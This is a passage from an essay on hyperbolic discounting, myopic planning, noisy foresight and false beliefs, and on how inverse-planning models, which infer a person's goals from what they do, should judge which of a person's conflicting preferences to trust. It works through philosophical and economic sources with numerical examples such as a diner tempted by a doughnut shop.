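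This argument defends hyperbolic discounting only in part, because it does not justify reversing a preference as time passes. Three months later, if the promise is still good, the person has learned that the risk is probably lower than they feared. With the numbers above, the average hazard rate falls from 0.25 to 0.14 per month. The $100, now six months away, is worth $53.85, so the person still prefers it to $50. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, notes that Sozou overlooks this and wrongly concludes that such a person would reverse.

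Dasgupta and Maskin make a similar objection in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*. They also say that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a reversal, since a person who becomes more patient should be even more determined to wait. In the example here, the determination stays about the same, because the $100 is worth about 1.08 times as much as the $50 at both dates. Either way, the hazard-rate argument justifies what people say in experiments conducted on a single day, but not planning to go to the café and then turning in at the doughnut shop.

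The argument still matters for inferring preferences, because a program given only one day's answers could fit them with a discount rate k and treat k as a planning bias when the person actually has a reasonable belief about risk. An assistant that then ignored k would tell the person to wait for every larger sum, even one promised by someone who may not pay. This mistake would do the most harm to people with the most reason to be impatient. Callender cites research suggesting that steep hyperbolic discounting can be the best policy for people who face high mortality, scarce meals or unsafe lodging.

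Dasgupta and Maskin also give their own explanation of how reversing a preference over time can be sensible. They replace uncertainty about whether a reward will come with uncertainty about when. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may strip the bush before the fruit ripens. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either fruit might ripen early.

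Suppose, again for illustration, that the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 5, while the blackberries are worth 14 and should ripen on day 10. Crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 a day, and each fruit has a 5% chance of ripening on each day before its expected date. At the start, the blackberries have an expected value of 7.0 and the raspberries 6.5, so the bird should watch the blackberries. If nothing has ripened by day 5, the raspberries have an expected value of 10, because they are about to ripen, and the blackberries only 9.3, so the bird should switch. The blackberries' expected value was higher at the start partly because they had a 50% chance of ripening early, and that chance has now fallen to a third.

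The bird learned that no fruit had come early, but an observer who recorded only its movements would see a textbook preference reversal. Callender makes a related point about the "marshmallow" experiments, in which a child can have a larger treat by waiting for the experimenter to return. The children don't know how long that will take, and McGuire and Kable have argued that giving up is often rational.

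Dasgupta and Maskin don't defend every reversal. They think evolution gave animals and people urges that suit typical situations, where the timing of rewards is uncertain, but that lead to bad choices when the timing is unusual. They cite an example from the economist Robert Strotz, in which people start saving for Christmas in January but spend the money on a summer holiday. These people can prevent this by using an account that locks the money away.

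The imaginary diner is more like the Christmas saver than the blackbird. The map is fixed, the diner knows how far away each restaurant is, and the doughnut arrives when expected. If the model is right about the diner's beliefs, turning in at the door looks like a change of mind without new information. That is much harder to establish for real people, because a program mostly can't observe what information they have.

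### Whether inconsistency is a defect

Paul Samuelson introduced the modern version of exponential discounting in 1937 because it was easy to work with, not as a standard of rationality. Callender quotes him as saying that any connection between utility in his model and "any welfare concept is disavowed". The model gained its authority when Strotz proved in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that never gives a person a reason to abandon an earlier plan just because time has passed. Economists then came to see such reversals as irrational because others could exploit people who made them.

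Ahmed illustrates the exploitation with someone who expects 60 units of wellbeing on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, this person values a unit on Thursday at 80% of a unit on Wednesday, so they agree to give up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 extra on Thursday. That leaves them with 40 and 90. On Tuesday, when Wednesday is only a day away, they value a unit on Thursday at just 20% of a unit on Wednesday, so they agree to give up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 extra on Wednesday. They end up with 50 on each day, but would have had 60 on each if they had refused both offers.

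Foreseeing the second offer doesn't help. If they turned down the first, they would still accept the second on Tuesday and end up with 70 and 20. On Monday they value that at 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86, compared with 90 for 50 and 50, so they still accept the first offer. Ahmed concludes cautiously that the result gives a reason to call such preferences irrational, but he says they are certainly inefficient.

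Callender doubts that it shows even that much. To exploit someone in this way, a person has to know when their preferences will switch and at what price, and most of us rarely meet anyone who does, so it may be reasonable not to worry about it. This reply is less reassuring when inverse planning is involved, because a company that had estimated a customer's utilities and discount rate would have the information Callender thinks is rare. Ahmed mentions annual gym memberships that people buy and then underuse as a possible example, although the economists who documented the habit suggested that overconfidence might explain it.

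Callender's other objections have more force. It isn't generally a defect to want something different from what one wanted before, because tastes change and people learn things. If a man bought a bright orange car and explained that he had preferred orange ten years ago, we would find him strange rather than admire his consistency. Callender allows that it is reasonable for earlier and later preferences to match when the earlier self correctly guessed everything that would happen in between, but thinks this is rare.

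Consistency doesn't protect anyone from ruin either, because an exponential discounter can have any level of impatience. Callender describes one who spends a fortune in a wild weekend while following a perfectly consistent plan.

Inconsistency is most plausibly a defect when it causes waste, as it does in Ahmed's example and in the gym, where the naive person pays for a membership and gets nothing. But this gives an assistant little guidance on which of two conflicting rankings to follow, because giving up either one would remove the conflict. A diner who always went straight to the nearest doughnut shop would also be consistent, as would a person who decided at the front desk never to join a gym.

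### Which ranking speaks for the person

Defenders of temporal neutrality think they can say which ranking is mistaken, because they hold that a good or bad experience matters equally whenever it happens, provided it is equally certain. Callender traces the idea through Henry Sidgwick, who thought that next year's feelings should matter as much to a person as the next minute's, and John Rawls, who held that a mere difference in time is no rational ground for caring more or less about something. Derek Parfit described a thing's place in time as a "purely positional property". This leads to what Meghan Sullivan calls the non-arbitrariness argument, that our preferences shouldn't depend on something that makes no difference to what we get.

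The argument is appealing in the diner's case. Between the start of the walk and the doughnut shop's door, nothing about either meal changes except how soon the diner could eat it. Under the neutral standard, the pleasure of the doughnut still counts in full and loses only the extra weight it gets from being close.

However, neutrality rules out much more than reversals. It implies that any discounting is a mistake, even steady exponential discounting. Greene's *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* argues for zero discounting as the normative standard. By that standard, the diner's view from the start of the walk is also mistaken, because it already undervalues the café. Neutrality and that view both rank the café first, but neutrality does so based on the undiscounted totals.

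Philosophers who agree that hyperbolic discounting is irrational disagree about what should replace it. Some accept any constant rate, and Spohn (2024), in *Indexical utility*, offers a new argument for exponential discounting. Callender builds what he considers the best case for exponential discounting by combining neutrality with consistency. If it is arbitrary for today's date to affect a person's attitude to delay, and inconsistent to change a ranking as time passes, then the person's preferences must be stationary, and stationarity (with some less controversial conditions) gives exponential discounting. Callender rejects this argument, partly because he doubts that we can separate a "pure" preference about time from the changes that come with it, such as ageing, fairly predictable shifts in taste, and death. He thinks a person who underwent none of these changes would be too unlike us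 for their preferences to tell us much about how we should discount.

A preference may be arbitrary even if it is hard to isolate, so this objection doesn't show that neutrality is false. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use neutrality to correct preferences inferred from behaviour, because they have to decide how much of a person's observed impatience is arbitrary. The length of the delay also matters. Callender accepts that if we set an alarm in the evening, we can reasonably hold ourselves to it in the morning, because so little changes overnight. The diner's walk is an even easier case. A smoker who weighs a cigarette now against an illness in thirty years is a much harder one, and some of the smoker's discounting might survive any amount of careful thought.

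Parfit made a well-known argument in favour of discounting. He thought we have a special reason to care about our own future partly because of psychological connectedness, meaning the memories, intentions and character traits that link us to our later selves. As these links weaken over time, it can be rational to care less about the distant future. On this view, discounting would count as a preference rather than an error.

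Ahmed argues that weakening identity can only justify the exploitable kind of discounting. Suppose a person loses half of their remaining memories and a fifth of their remaining character traits each day, which he admits is unrealistically fast. If both count equally, a delay from tomorrow to the day after leaves 68% of a reward's value, while the same delay a day later leaves 72%. Memories disappear faster, so the remaining links are increasingly character traits, and impatience falls as rewards get further away. Callender cites this paper as a defence of discounting for weakening identity, but Ahmed argues against it.

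The arithmetic is the same as in the hazard-rate argument, since both average several exponential curves that fall at different speeds. Ahmed points out that it would also apply if people's decisions combined the outputs of two mental systems, one patient and one impatient. A nearly hyperbolic curve could therefore come from uncertainty about risk, declining concern for one's later self, or conflict between parts of the mind. A modeller might reasonably classify these as beliefs, preferences and biases respectively. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Podgorski (2025) observes that people commonly regard some ways of caring about time as rational and others as not, but that it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

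### What regret and commitment show

If philosophy doesn't settle which ranking reflects a person's preferences, the person's own attitudes might. People often regret giving in to temptation, and some take steps to prevent it. Both seem to show that people favour the ranking they make at a distance from the temptation.

Regret is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks. In Callender's story of the wild weekend, an exponential discounter wakes up on Monday with unpaid bills and regrets everything, even though their preferences were consistent by the economists' standard. Callender attributes the regret to people discounting the past as well. A pleasure counts for less once it is over, while its costs may still be to come.

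This makes regret depend on the order of events. After eating the doughnut, the diner has already had the 10 and still faces the −8, so they may well wish they had gone without. They might feel this even if every other restaurant was closed and the doughnut, with a total of 2, was worth having. With exercise, the cost comes first. Someone who has finished a workout has only the benefit ahead of them and will tend to be glad they went, even if it wasn't worth the effort. Judgments made afterwards are therefore likely to favour self-denial whether or not it was the better choice.

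A wish that a person has both before and after giving in is better evidence of a mistake than a wish they have at only one of those times. A smoker who wants to quit, for example, has that wish before the next cigarette as well as after the last one. The smoker has judged their own conduct, and an assistant would need a reason to overrule that judgement. But the evidence for it comes from what the smoker says or thinks, not from the record of daily cigarettes.

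Commitment is different because it shows up in behaviour. Ericson and Laibson mention a smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet and a shopper who keeps ice cream out of his trolley so he won't eat it later. The long detour in the 2016 paper is similar evidence. If people give something up to restrict their own later choices, they apparently don't trust those choices.

People are usually willing to pay little to restrict their own future choices, even in laboratory experiments designed to measure the demand. Ericson and Laibson list the reason for this as an open question, along with why pure commitment is so rare in markets. One possible explanation is naivety, since people who don't expect to give in to temptation have no reason to restrict themselves. People can therefore be very inconsistent over time and still show little demand for commitment.

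People with consistent preferences can also want commitment. Ericson and Laibson classify theories of present-focused behaviour by whether preferences are consistent over time and whether people want commitment, and they find theories for all four combinations. In some models of temptation, a person's preferences are consistent but resisting something within reach is unpleasant. Such a person might pay to keep doughnuts out of the house even if they would never have eaten one. Their commitment is evidence that they find temptation unpleasant, but not that they would otherwise have chosen wrongly.

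The gym example suggests another reason for low demand. A sophisticated person at the front desk would pay up to 1 for a contract that forced them to exercise, because joining and exercising is worth 1 to them and going home is worth 0. The same contract is worth 13 by the undiscounted standard. An assistant that used this standard and found that its user would pay only 1 would have to conclude that the user was wrong about the value of exercise even when planning calmly ahead. Low willingness to pay therefore suggests that people's distant view is some way from the undiscounted one, though it doesn't refute the claim that people side with their distant view.

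Ericson and Laibson leave open what standard economists should use to judge choices over time, and the evidence on commitment doesn't settle the question. At most, we can use it to identify some people who don't want to be held to the choices they make in the moment. We can learn little from it about the larger number who never ask for help.

### Whether to drop the near view

Even if the distant view deserves more weight, it does not follow that the near view deserves none, or that the utilities left after removing it are what the person really wants. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects to this inference because it pictures the person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

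The 2016 model has much the same structure, with the undiscounted utilities as the inner part and the discount rate k as the outer part. This is a harmless way to organise a program, but it becomes a substantial claim about people if the inner part is supposed to be the person and the outer part an obstacle. In the gym example with a benefit of 20, the undiscounted utilities favour exercising, but the actual person, at the desk, doesn't want to exercise and wouldn't want to after joining. Nothing they do reveals a preference for exercise. That preference exists only because of how the modeller divided their behaviour into utilities and discounting.

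*The econ within or the econ above* answers this criticism by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is about how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a purified preference can result from applying a standard of coherence to the preferences a person already has, and needn't belong to an agent hidden inside that person.

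That seems a good answer to the charge of inventing an inner agent. It doesn't restore the case for dropping the near view, though, because the gym-goer's rankings would become coherent if they gave up either the wish to exercise or the wish to go home. To choose between these, an assistant needs a reason to think one ranking is better, and that reason would again have to come from neutrality or the person's own considered judgment.

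An assistant could also do without a true utility function by counting one outcome as better than another only if the person would agree at every point in time, or at least never disagree. Economists who think of a person as a series of selves call this Pareto efficiency between selves. In *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a set of lecture slides on the work of Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, Sarver (2024) mentions it as an alternative to judging people by their long-run utility, which gives no special weight to the present.

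Sarver illustrates the rule's effect with a student who has to write a paper on one of four days. The effort required is 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the day, and the reward is the same whenever the paper is done. The student gives full weight to effort today and half weight to anything later.

A naive student compares a cost of 3 today with half of tomorrow's cost of 5, and waits. The student waits again on day two, comparing 5 with half of 8, and on day three, comparing 8 with half of 13, and so writes the paper on the last day at a cost of 13. A sophisticated student knows on day two that the day-three self would put the paper off again, so waiting would mean writing it on day four. Since 5 is less than half of 13, this student writes it on day two. A student with no present bias would write it on day one.

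| Student | Day of writing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1 | 3 |
| Present bias, foreseen | 2 | 5 |
| Present bias, not foreseen | 4 | 13 |

Impatience leaves the student 2 worse off, and failing to foresee it leaves them another 8 worse off. The student's selves disagree about the loss of 2, because on day one the student would rather face 5 tomorrow than 3 today. But they all agree that finishing on day two is better than finishing on day four, so an assistant could warn the naive student about the loss of 8 without taking sides between the student's present and future selves. The naive gym-goer's wasted membership fee is a similar case.

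Correcting people's predictions about themselves while leaving their impatience alone can make them worse off, as Sarver's next example shows. The student can now see a film on one of four weekends, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. Without present bias, the student would wait for the 13. The naive student intends to wait, but gives in on the third weekend and gets 8. The sophisticated student foresees giving in on the third weekend. On the second weekend they would therefore take 5 at once over 8 later, which present bias halves to 4. Foreseeing that too, they take 3 on the first weekend over 5 later, which is halved to 2.5. Accurate self-knowledge leaves them with 5 less than the naive student. By the rule of agreement between selves this is a plain loss, since even on the first weekend the student would rather have 8 on the third weekend than 3 now.

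Sarver gives a general version of the contrast. When the costs of an activity are immediate, even a slight present bias can cause very large losses for naive people, while sophisticated people's losses approach zero as the bias does. When the rewards are immediate, the pattern reverses. So whether it helps to tell someone the truth about their future behaviour depends on what they are deciding and on whether the assistant can also help them keep to a plan.

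The rule of agreement between selves can't settle cases where the selves disagree. It doesn't determine whether the gym-goer should exercise after joining, because they wanted to when they signed up but don't want to now that they are a member. For the same reason, it doesn't determine whether the diner should have the doughnut or go on to the café.

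## Short planning horizons and other limits on foresight

The diners discussed so far weigh every consequence of a meal, even if they give the later ones little weight. Many real people would eat the doughnut without thinking about the next hour at all. Myopia, in the sense modellers use, is planning that ignores consequences beyond a fixed number of steps. An agent with a horizon of n steps weights a reward t steps away by

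$$w(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \le n \\ 0 & \text{if } t > n \end{cases}$$

A discounter gives every future reward some weight, however small, while a myopic agent gives none to rewards beyond its planning horizon, even if it cares about them. For example, someone can care a great deal about their health at seventy but never consider it when choosing lunch.

### Agents with a fixed horizon

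Evans and colleagues added agents with limited foresight to inverse planning in a 2015 paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, the paper covers "greedy" and "myopic" agents, along with agents who find approximately optimal plans by running random simulations. Evans and three co-authors call the first two "reward-myopic" and "update-myopic" in their online book.

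The reward-myopic agent follows the formula above and replans at every step. In the earlier example, the doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, while the café, two steps further along the road, gives 2 and then 8. The table shows how much of each total falls within the diner's horizon.

| Horizon | At the start: doughnut / café | At the doughnut shop's door: doughnut / café |
|---|---|---|
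| 0 steps | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 1 step | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| 3 steps | 10 / 0 | 2 / 10 |
| 6 steps | 2 / 10 | 2 / 10 |

A diner with a horizon of 0 or 1 eats the doughnut and looks just like someone who gave in to temptation. A diner with a horizon of 3 behaves more oddly, setting out for a doughnut but walking on to the café after reaching the door and foreseeing both meals in full.

When a myopic agent chooses between two single rewards, any reversal is from the smaller, sooner reward to the larger, later one. Someone with a 30-day horizon would choose $100 in 30 days over $110 in 31, because only the $100 is within the horizon. The next day both are, so they would switch to the $110. A hyperbolic discounter switches in the opposite direction. A program with data on the same person's choices at both dates could therefore sometimes distinguish myopia from hyperbolic discounting, but it could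 not do so from the doughnut choice alone.

The book presents myopia as a shortcut that saves computation, because a myopic planner considers only nearby states, while a perfect planner has to consider every state it could ever reach. The shortcut can work well when an agent repeatedly picks between two options with unknown payoffs. An agent that considered only the immediate reward, and chose with some randomness, averaged close to the best possible score over 100 rounds of this task. Myopia works badly for climbing mountains, where the effort gets worse until the summit.

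An update-myopic agent counts all future rewards but assumes that it will stop learning after a certain point. Suppose a visitor to a city knows one restaurant of quality 3. A few blocks away are two others, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, and the visitor can tell which is which only by walking up to them. A good planner goes to look. An update-myopic visitor who assumes they will stop learning before they get there expects to pick blindly, for an average quality of 2.5, and may settle for the restaurant they know.

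If a program doesn't allow for short horizons, it can badly overestimate how much someone likes what they already know. In another of the book's examples, a person can take chocolate on each turn or try an alternative. They think there is a 30% chance that the alternative gives champagne every time, worth 20, and otherwise it gives nothing. With ten turns left, trying it once is worth the risk unless chocolate is worth more than 16.2:

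$$0.3 \times 20 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 9c > 10c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < 16.2$$

A person who considers only the current turn will refuse whenever chocolate is worth more than 6. The book's priors start the estimate for chocolate at about 10. One refusal raises it to about 20 if the program assumes perfect planning, and to about 15 if it allows for myopia. The gap is wider when more turns are left, because a perfect planner would have had more reason to experiment.

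Both versions put the full value of every outcome in the utility function and the cutoff in the planner. An assistant that keeps only the utility function will therefore assume the person wants all outcomes beyond their planning horizon weighed in full.

### Two systems with different goals

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) divides the agent differently. Following a common idea in psychology, a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2 share control of behaviour. Each system has its own reward function and exponential discount rate. System 1 proposes an action, and system 2 can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so.

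In the paper's example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1's rewards are 1 for the doughnut and 0 for the kale, and system 2's are −1 and 1. Overriding system 1 subtracts a penalty from system 2's reward, equal to ψ times whatever system 1 loses. The dieter picks the kale when 1 − ψ is at least −1, so when ψ is at most 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, both systems discount it, but system 1 does so more steeply, so the penalty shrinks more than system 2's rewards do. With the discount factors Peysakhovich uses elsewhere in the paper, 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the limit rises to 3.3. A dieter with ψ between 2 and 3.3 eats a doughnut today but orders kale for tomorrow.

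Peysakhovich then simulated dieters on a grid and tried to recover their goals from their movements. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes one stable reward function, inferred that they liked doughnuts, since those who started next to the doughnut ate it. The error persisted even with the true discount rates and 50 simulated walks from every starting square. A designer who relied on this result would offer the dieter a doughnut rather than nothing, leaving the dieter worse off by system 2's standard. The dual-system method recovered both reward functions and correctly identified that only system 1 favoured doughnuts. It was less reliable when it wrongly assumed that system 1 does, or does not, anticipate being overridden. One of these wrong assumptions still gave the correct ranking of the foods, but the other led to the same error as the ordinary method.

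"Correctly" here means that the method found the numbers Peysakhovich had put in. Inferring what the dieter wants from those numbers requires a further assumption, which Peysakhovich states openly. An analyst using the model can always tell whether an intervention helps, "provided we assume system 2 utility is an individual's true utility". The analyst therefore still has to choose between systems. Peysakhovich presents the model as having an advantage over hyperbolic models, which require the analyst to choose between a person's selves at different times, but this shows only that the assumption is convenient.

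This choice also removes more than the 2016 model does. Evans and colleagues' utility function still counts the pleasure of the doughnut in full, but in the dual-system example that pleasure belongs to system 1, so it is left out of the dieter's "true" utility. Peysakhovich gives some reason to trust system 1 less, since it may learn from experience that doughnuts are delicious without ever registering a cost that arrives much later. That is a good argument for adding the cost, but not for ignoring the taste.

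Restraint also lowers a person's reward. A dieter with ψ = 1.5 who eats kale with a doughnut in reach gets a net reward of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. An assistant that counted only system 2's reward would record the meal as a success worth 1.

### Mistakes in the search for a plan

Ignoring all rewards beyond a fixed horizon is a poor way to model someone working towards a distant goal. If the only reward is ten steps away and the horizon is three steps, a myopic agent has no reason to move in any particular direction, but people usually head roughly the right way and work out the details later.

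*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models limited planning directly. Its agent searches for a route to its goal but examines only a limited number of states before acting. It favours states that look easy to reach and close to the goal, with some randomness. When it reaches the limit, it heads for the state it selected most recently, and it plans again once it gets there or meets something unexpected. The limit is random, and two parameters describe how persistent the planner is, including how likely it is to continue after each state it examines.

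The paper illustrates this with a puzzle where keys open doors and gems lie behind them. An agent that wants the blue gem spends its only key on a door that brings it nearer, then gets stuck because it needed to collect two other keys first. A model that treats goals as always achievable has trouble explaining this move because no sensible route to the blue gem passes through a dead end. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. It keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and partial plan, extends each one as the agent moves, and drops those that fit badly. The paper reports that the program outperformed a standard Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning, often with far less computation.

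The bias here makes the agent search too little when planning, but does not change its goal. In 2021, Alanqary and colleagues extended the approach to agents who also confuse their goal with a similar one, or who plan well but make mistakes in carrying out the plan. Some later models drop the limit on search. In the softmax model of *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), a wasteful detour would have to come from a false belief or from noise. Other modellers limit memory instead. A person who has forgotten half of what they saw can plan perfectly with the rest and still take a bad route.

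### One early choice and four explanations

If someone takes a reward worth 10 now over one worth 15 in five weeks, a model that includes no biases implies that they value the later reward at less than 10. Each row of the table gives an alternative explanation, with a parameter that produces the same choice. The last column assumes that the 10 is still available and that a clear description of the later reward is enough to make the person consider it.

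| Explanation | Weight given to the later reward | If both were 20 weeks later | If the person knew exactly what the 15 would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady impatience, factor 0.9 a week | 8.9 | Takes the 10 | Takes the 10 |
| Time inconsistency, k = 0.2 | 7.5 | Waits | Takes the 10 |
| Unexamined consequences, horizon of 4 weeks | 0 | Considers neither | Waits |
| Noisy forecasts | 7.5 on average | Usually waits | Waits |

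The second and fourth rows have the same number because a perfectly patient person whose forecasts get noisier the further ahead they look will behave, on average, like a hyperbolic discounter, as Gabaix and Laibson (2017) proved in *Myopia and Discounting*.

The person in their model tries to imagine how good a future reward will be. The result is an unbiased but noisy signal s, whose noise has variance σ²t for a reward t steps away. The person also knows how much rewards of this kind tend to vary, which gives a prior with variance σᵤ² and, in the simplest case, a mean of zero. Bayes' rule then tells them to shrink the signal towards the prior:

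$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid s] = \frac{s}{1 + \alpha t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

This is the hyperbolic curve, with α in place of k. (If the prior mean isn't zero, forecasts shrink towards that mean instead, and some modest rewards look better the further off they are.)

In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a driver sees a pothole far ahead. Swerving now would mean a loss of 2, and hitting the pothole a loss of 4. Most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1, and the view is so poor that the noise has nine times the variance of the prior. The driver's estimate therefore moves, on average, only a tenth of the way from 1 to 4, to 1.3. This is less than the loss from swerving, so the driver stays on course and hits the pothole. Nobody would infer from this that the driver didn't care about future damage to the car.

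Forecasters of this kind also reverse their choices. Most prefer the 15 when both the 10 and the 15 are far off, and most take the 10 when it is available immediately. An observer who knows the true values can predict the switch. Unlike sophisticated discounters, though, these forecasters don't want to bind themselves, because they will have better information when they make the later choice. A patient person with imprecise foresight would never give anything up to restrict a later choice, so the diner who took a long detour to avoid the doughnut shop can't be such a person.

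When people don't pay for commitment, we can learn much less from their choices. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who fits a discounting model to these forecasters' choices. The scientist recovers a neat discount function and can't tell from the fit that the forecasters don't discount. A program based on the 2016 model would similarly probably report a naive discounter with k equal to α. Its resulting actions would be right by luck, because these people are trying to maximise the undiscounted utilities.

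If people seem impatient because they forecast poorly, they should look more patient when they know the subject well or have had time to think. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% a second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all when the same trade-off resembled foraging. They also cite a programme that explained to older workers what they would gain by claiming their pensions later. In the following year, the share of them in work was four percentage points higher. These results show that poor foresight contributes to impatient behaviour, but not that it explains all of it. Gabaix and Laibson expect it to coexist with ordinary discounting and present bias.

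### The same pattern without any delay

People may struggle to value delayed rewards even if they can foresee them perfectly, because the calculation is hard. To test this, *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) asked the same 500 people to value both delayed sums, such as $50 in 12 months, and "mirrors" of these sums, such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% each time and paid immediately. The correct value of this mirror is $30.64. Nobody has to wait for the money, so neither temptation nor impatience can affect how people value it.

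People made nearly the same pattern of choices in both tasks. They undervalued money that had shrunk a few times and overvalued money that had shrunk many times. Converted into yearly rates, these answers make people look very impatient over short intervals and much less so over long ones, which is the usual evidence for hyperbolic discounting. The implied impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year with real delays and by 4.8 points, or 86% as much, in the mirrors.

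Enke and colleagues also asked 645 other people how sure they were that their answers about delayed money reflected what they really thought, and repeated some of the questions. People expressed some doubt about 75% of their answers and gave a different answer to 60% of the repeated questions. Among answers with no sign of doubt or inconsistency, the decline in impatience was only a tenth as strong as among the rest. The delayed money was hypothetical, but the researchers found similar links in a version with 500 people and real food-delivery vouchers. The decline in impatience was stronger when they wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems and set a time limit.

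They conclude that these behaviours are "errors to be reduced, rather than preferences to be accommodated". The evidence is strong for the shape of the curve. A model of present bias fitted to answers from the mirrors gave immediate money an advantage of about 15%, even though all of the money was immediate. If those answers were labelled as choices about delayed payments, an inverse planner would infer a bias about time from errors in arithmetic.

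The result is more limited than it may seem from the 86% figure. People who valued the mirrors highly also tended to value delayed money highly, but the correlation was 0.34, so each measure explains only about 12% of the variation in the other. That correlation is high for this field, but it leaves plenty of room for real differences in how people feel about waiting. The experiments also used money and vouchers, and choosing between dollar amounts on a screen is a poor proxy for deciding whether to eat a doughnut within reach.

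The researchers still found one sign of present bias. When they moved both payments several months into the future, people became more patient about the gap between them, by about 4 percentage points a year. The equivalent change in the mirrors made people look less patient, so hard arithmetic can't explain this effect. The effect was much smaller than the present bias that economists would normally infer from the curve.

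People in the study who were sure of their answers behaved almost like exponential discounters, but they still discounted the future, so the study doesn't suggest that a person without errors would be perfectly patient. Enke and colleagues chose the 4% shrinkage to match the monthly discount rate they estimated from real delays, which comes to about 39% a year. An assistant that corrected only the mistakes this study identifies would still be left with a steadily impatient person, whom the 2016 model cannot represent.

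Gabaix and Laibson's theory doesn't explain the mirror results as it stands, because it attributes the noise to imagining the future and the mirrors involve no future. The two accounts also call for different remedies. A vivid description of retirement might help someone who has trouble imagining the future, but someone who can't compound 4% twelve times needs help with the arithmetic, such as a calculator.

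### When looking no further is a choice

Limits on foresight are easier to call errors than impatience is, because the correction can come from the person's own goals. The driver would have swerved if the pothole had been visible. We can call this an error without choosing between an earlier and a later self, or arguing that time shouldn't matter. We can also test for such errors without a theory of rationality, by telling the person about the consequence and seeing whether they choose differently. In the table above, the myopic person and the noisy forecaster would wait once they knew about the 15, while the two discounters would still take the 10. Gabaix and Laibson rely on this when they argue that discounting caused by poor foresight has no normative weight, since it would vanish if people were fully informed.

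An error in this sense needn't be irrational. The driver made the best decision available from that distance, so "error" here means the difference between what the driver did and what they would have done with a clearer view.

The main difficulty is that people often choose how far to look ahead, and someone who stops early may have judged that more thought wasn't worth the time and effort. Suppose the effort of examining one more lunch option reduces a person's utility by 0.5, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the option is better by 3. The expected gain is 0.3, less than the 0.5 lost to effort, so stopping is sensible. One time in ten, an observer who knows all the options will see the person miss a better lunch and will record a planning failure, because the observer's model leaves out the person's preference for saving effort.

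Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly accept this. They justify their search limit by the principle that agents tend to avoid demanding computation, and they describe a planner who "may choose to give up". But their model draws the limit from the same distribution whatever the goal is. If someone gives up quickly on finding a birthday present but spends a week planning a fishing trip, the difference is evidence about what they care about, and the model can't use it. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which people made more patient choices when the stakes were higher, as we would expect if people think harder about what matters to them.

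How much this matters when designing an assistant depends on who does the extra thinking. A person's preference for less effort is a reason not to make them compare twelve restaurants, but it is no reason to withhold a better restaurant the assistant has already found, since they would presumably like the better lunch and need do no extra work to get it. An assistant can therefore often correct the result while respecting the person's decision to stop thinking.

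Telling people about the better option doesn't work if they prefer not to know. Someone may want to wander through a city without a plan, or to eat a doughnut without hearing about its effects over the next hour. Their behaviour looks like that of a person with a short planning horizon, but they were trying to avoid the information.

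## How the models treat false beliefs

A false belief is the easiest deviation to call an error, because people who act on bad information usually lack the truth rather than avoid it. A diner who walks to a noodle shop, unaware that it has closed, is neither giving in to temptation nor failing to plan far enough ahead. Most of us would tell the diner about the closure without asking which of the diner's conflicting preferences we were favouring.

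Evans and colleagues represent a belief as a probability distribution p(s) over the states the world might be in. When the diner observes something new, o, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

$$p(s \mid o) \propto p(s)\,p(o \mid s)$$

The planner calculates the expected utility of each action in every possible state, then averages the results, weighting each state by how likely the diner thinks it is. The planning is therefore sound given the diner's belief, and the choice is a deviation only when compared with what a diner who knew the facts would do.

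Suppose noodles are worth 10 to the diner and a meal at the café is worth 6. The noodle shop is on a longer road to the café, and a diner who finds the shop closed gets only 5 from the café because of the extra walking. A diner who thinks the shop is 90% likely to be open values the longer road at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, which is more than 6, so they take it. From a distance, they see that the shop's lights are off, which happens 80% of the time when it is closed and 10% of the time when it is open. Their confidence that it is open falls to 53%, but they should keep walking, because the longer road was worth taking at any chance above 20%.

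Diners in the model always reason correctly from their starting beliefs, but many people don't. If someone saw the closed sign on Monday and kept walking to the shop every day that week, a false belief could explain only Monday's trip, unless the modeller allowed for the shop to reopen. The model would have to attribute the other trips to noise or to something the person liked about the route.

### The closed noodle shop

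In the 2016 paper, the sophisticated diner reaches the café by a long detour that avoids a doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues also consider a version in which the noodle shop is closed and the diner may not know it. The detour could then mean the diner wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. It could still mean the diner was avoiding temptation, or that their choices are very noisy.

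The model's inferences about the diner's belief and taste depend on each other. The detour is evidence of a taste for noodles only to the extent that the diner mistakenly believed the shop was open. If the diner was confident that it was open, the route is most plausible when noodles have a high utility, because otherwise the diner wouldn't have headed there, but if the diner didn't think it was open, the route is equally plausible whether or not they like noodles.

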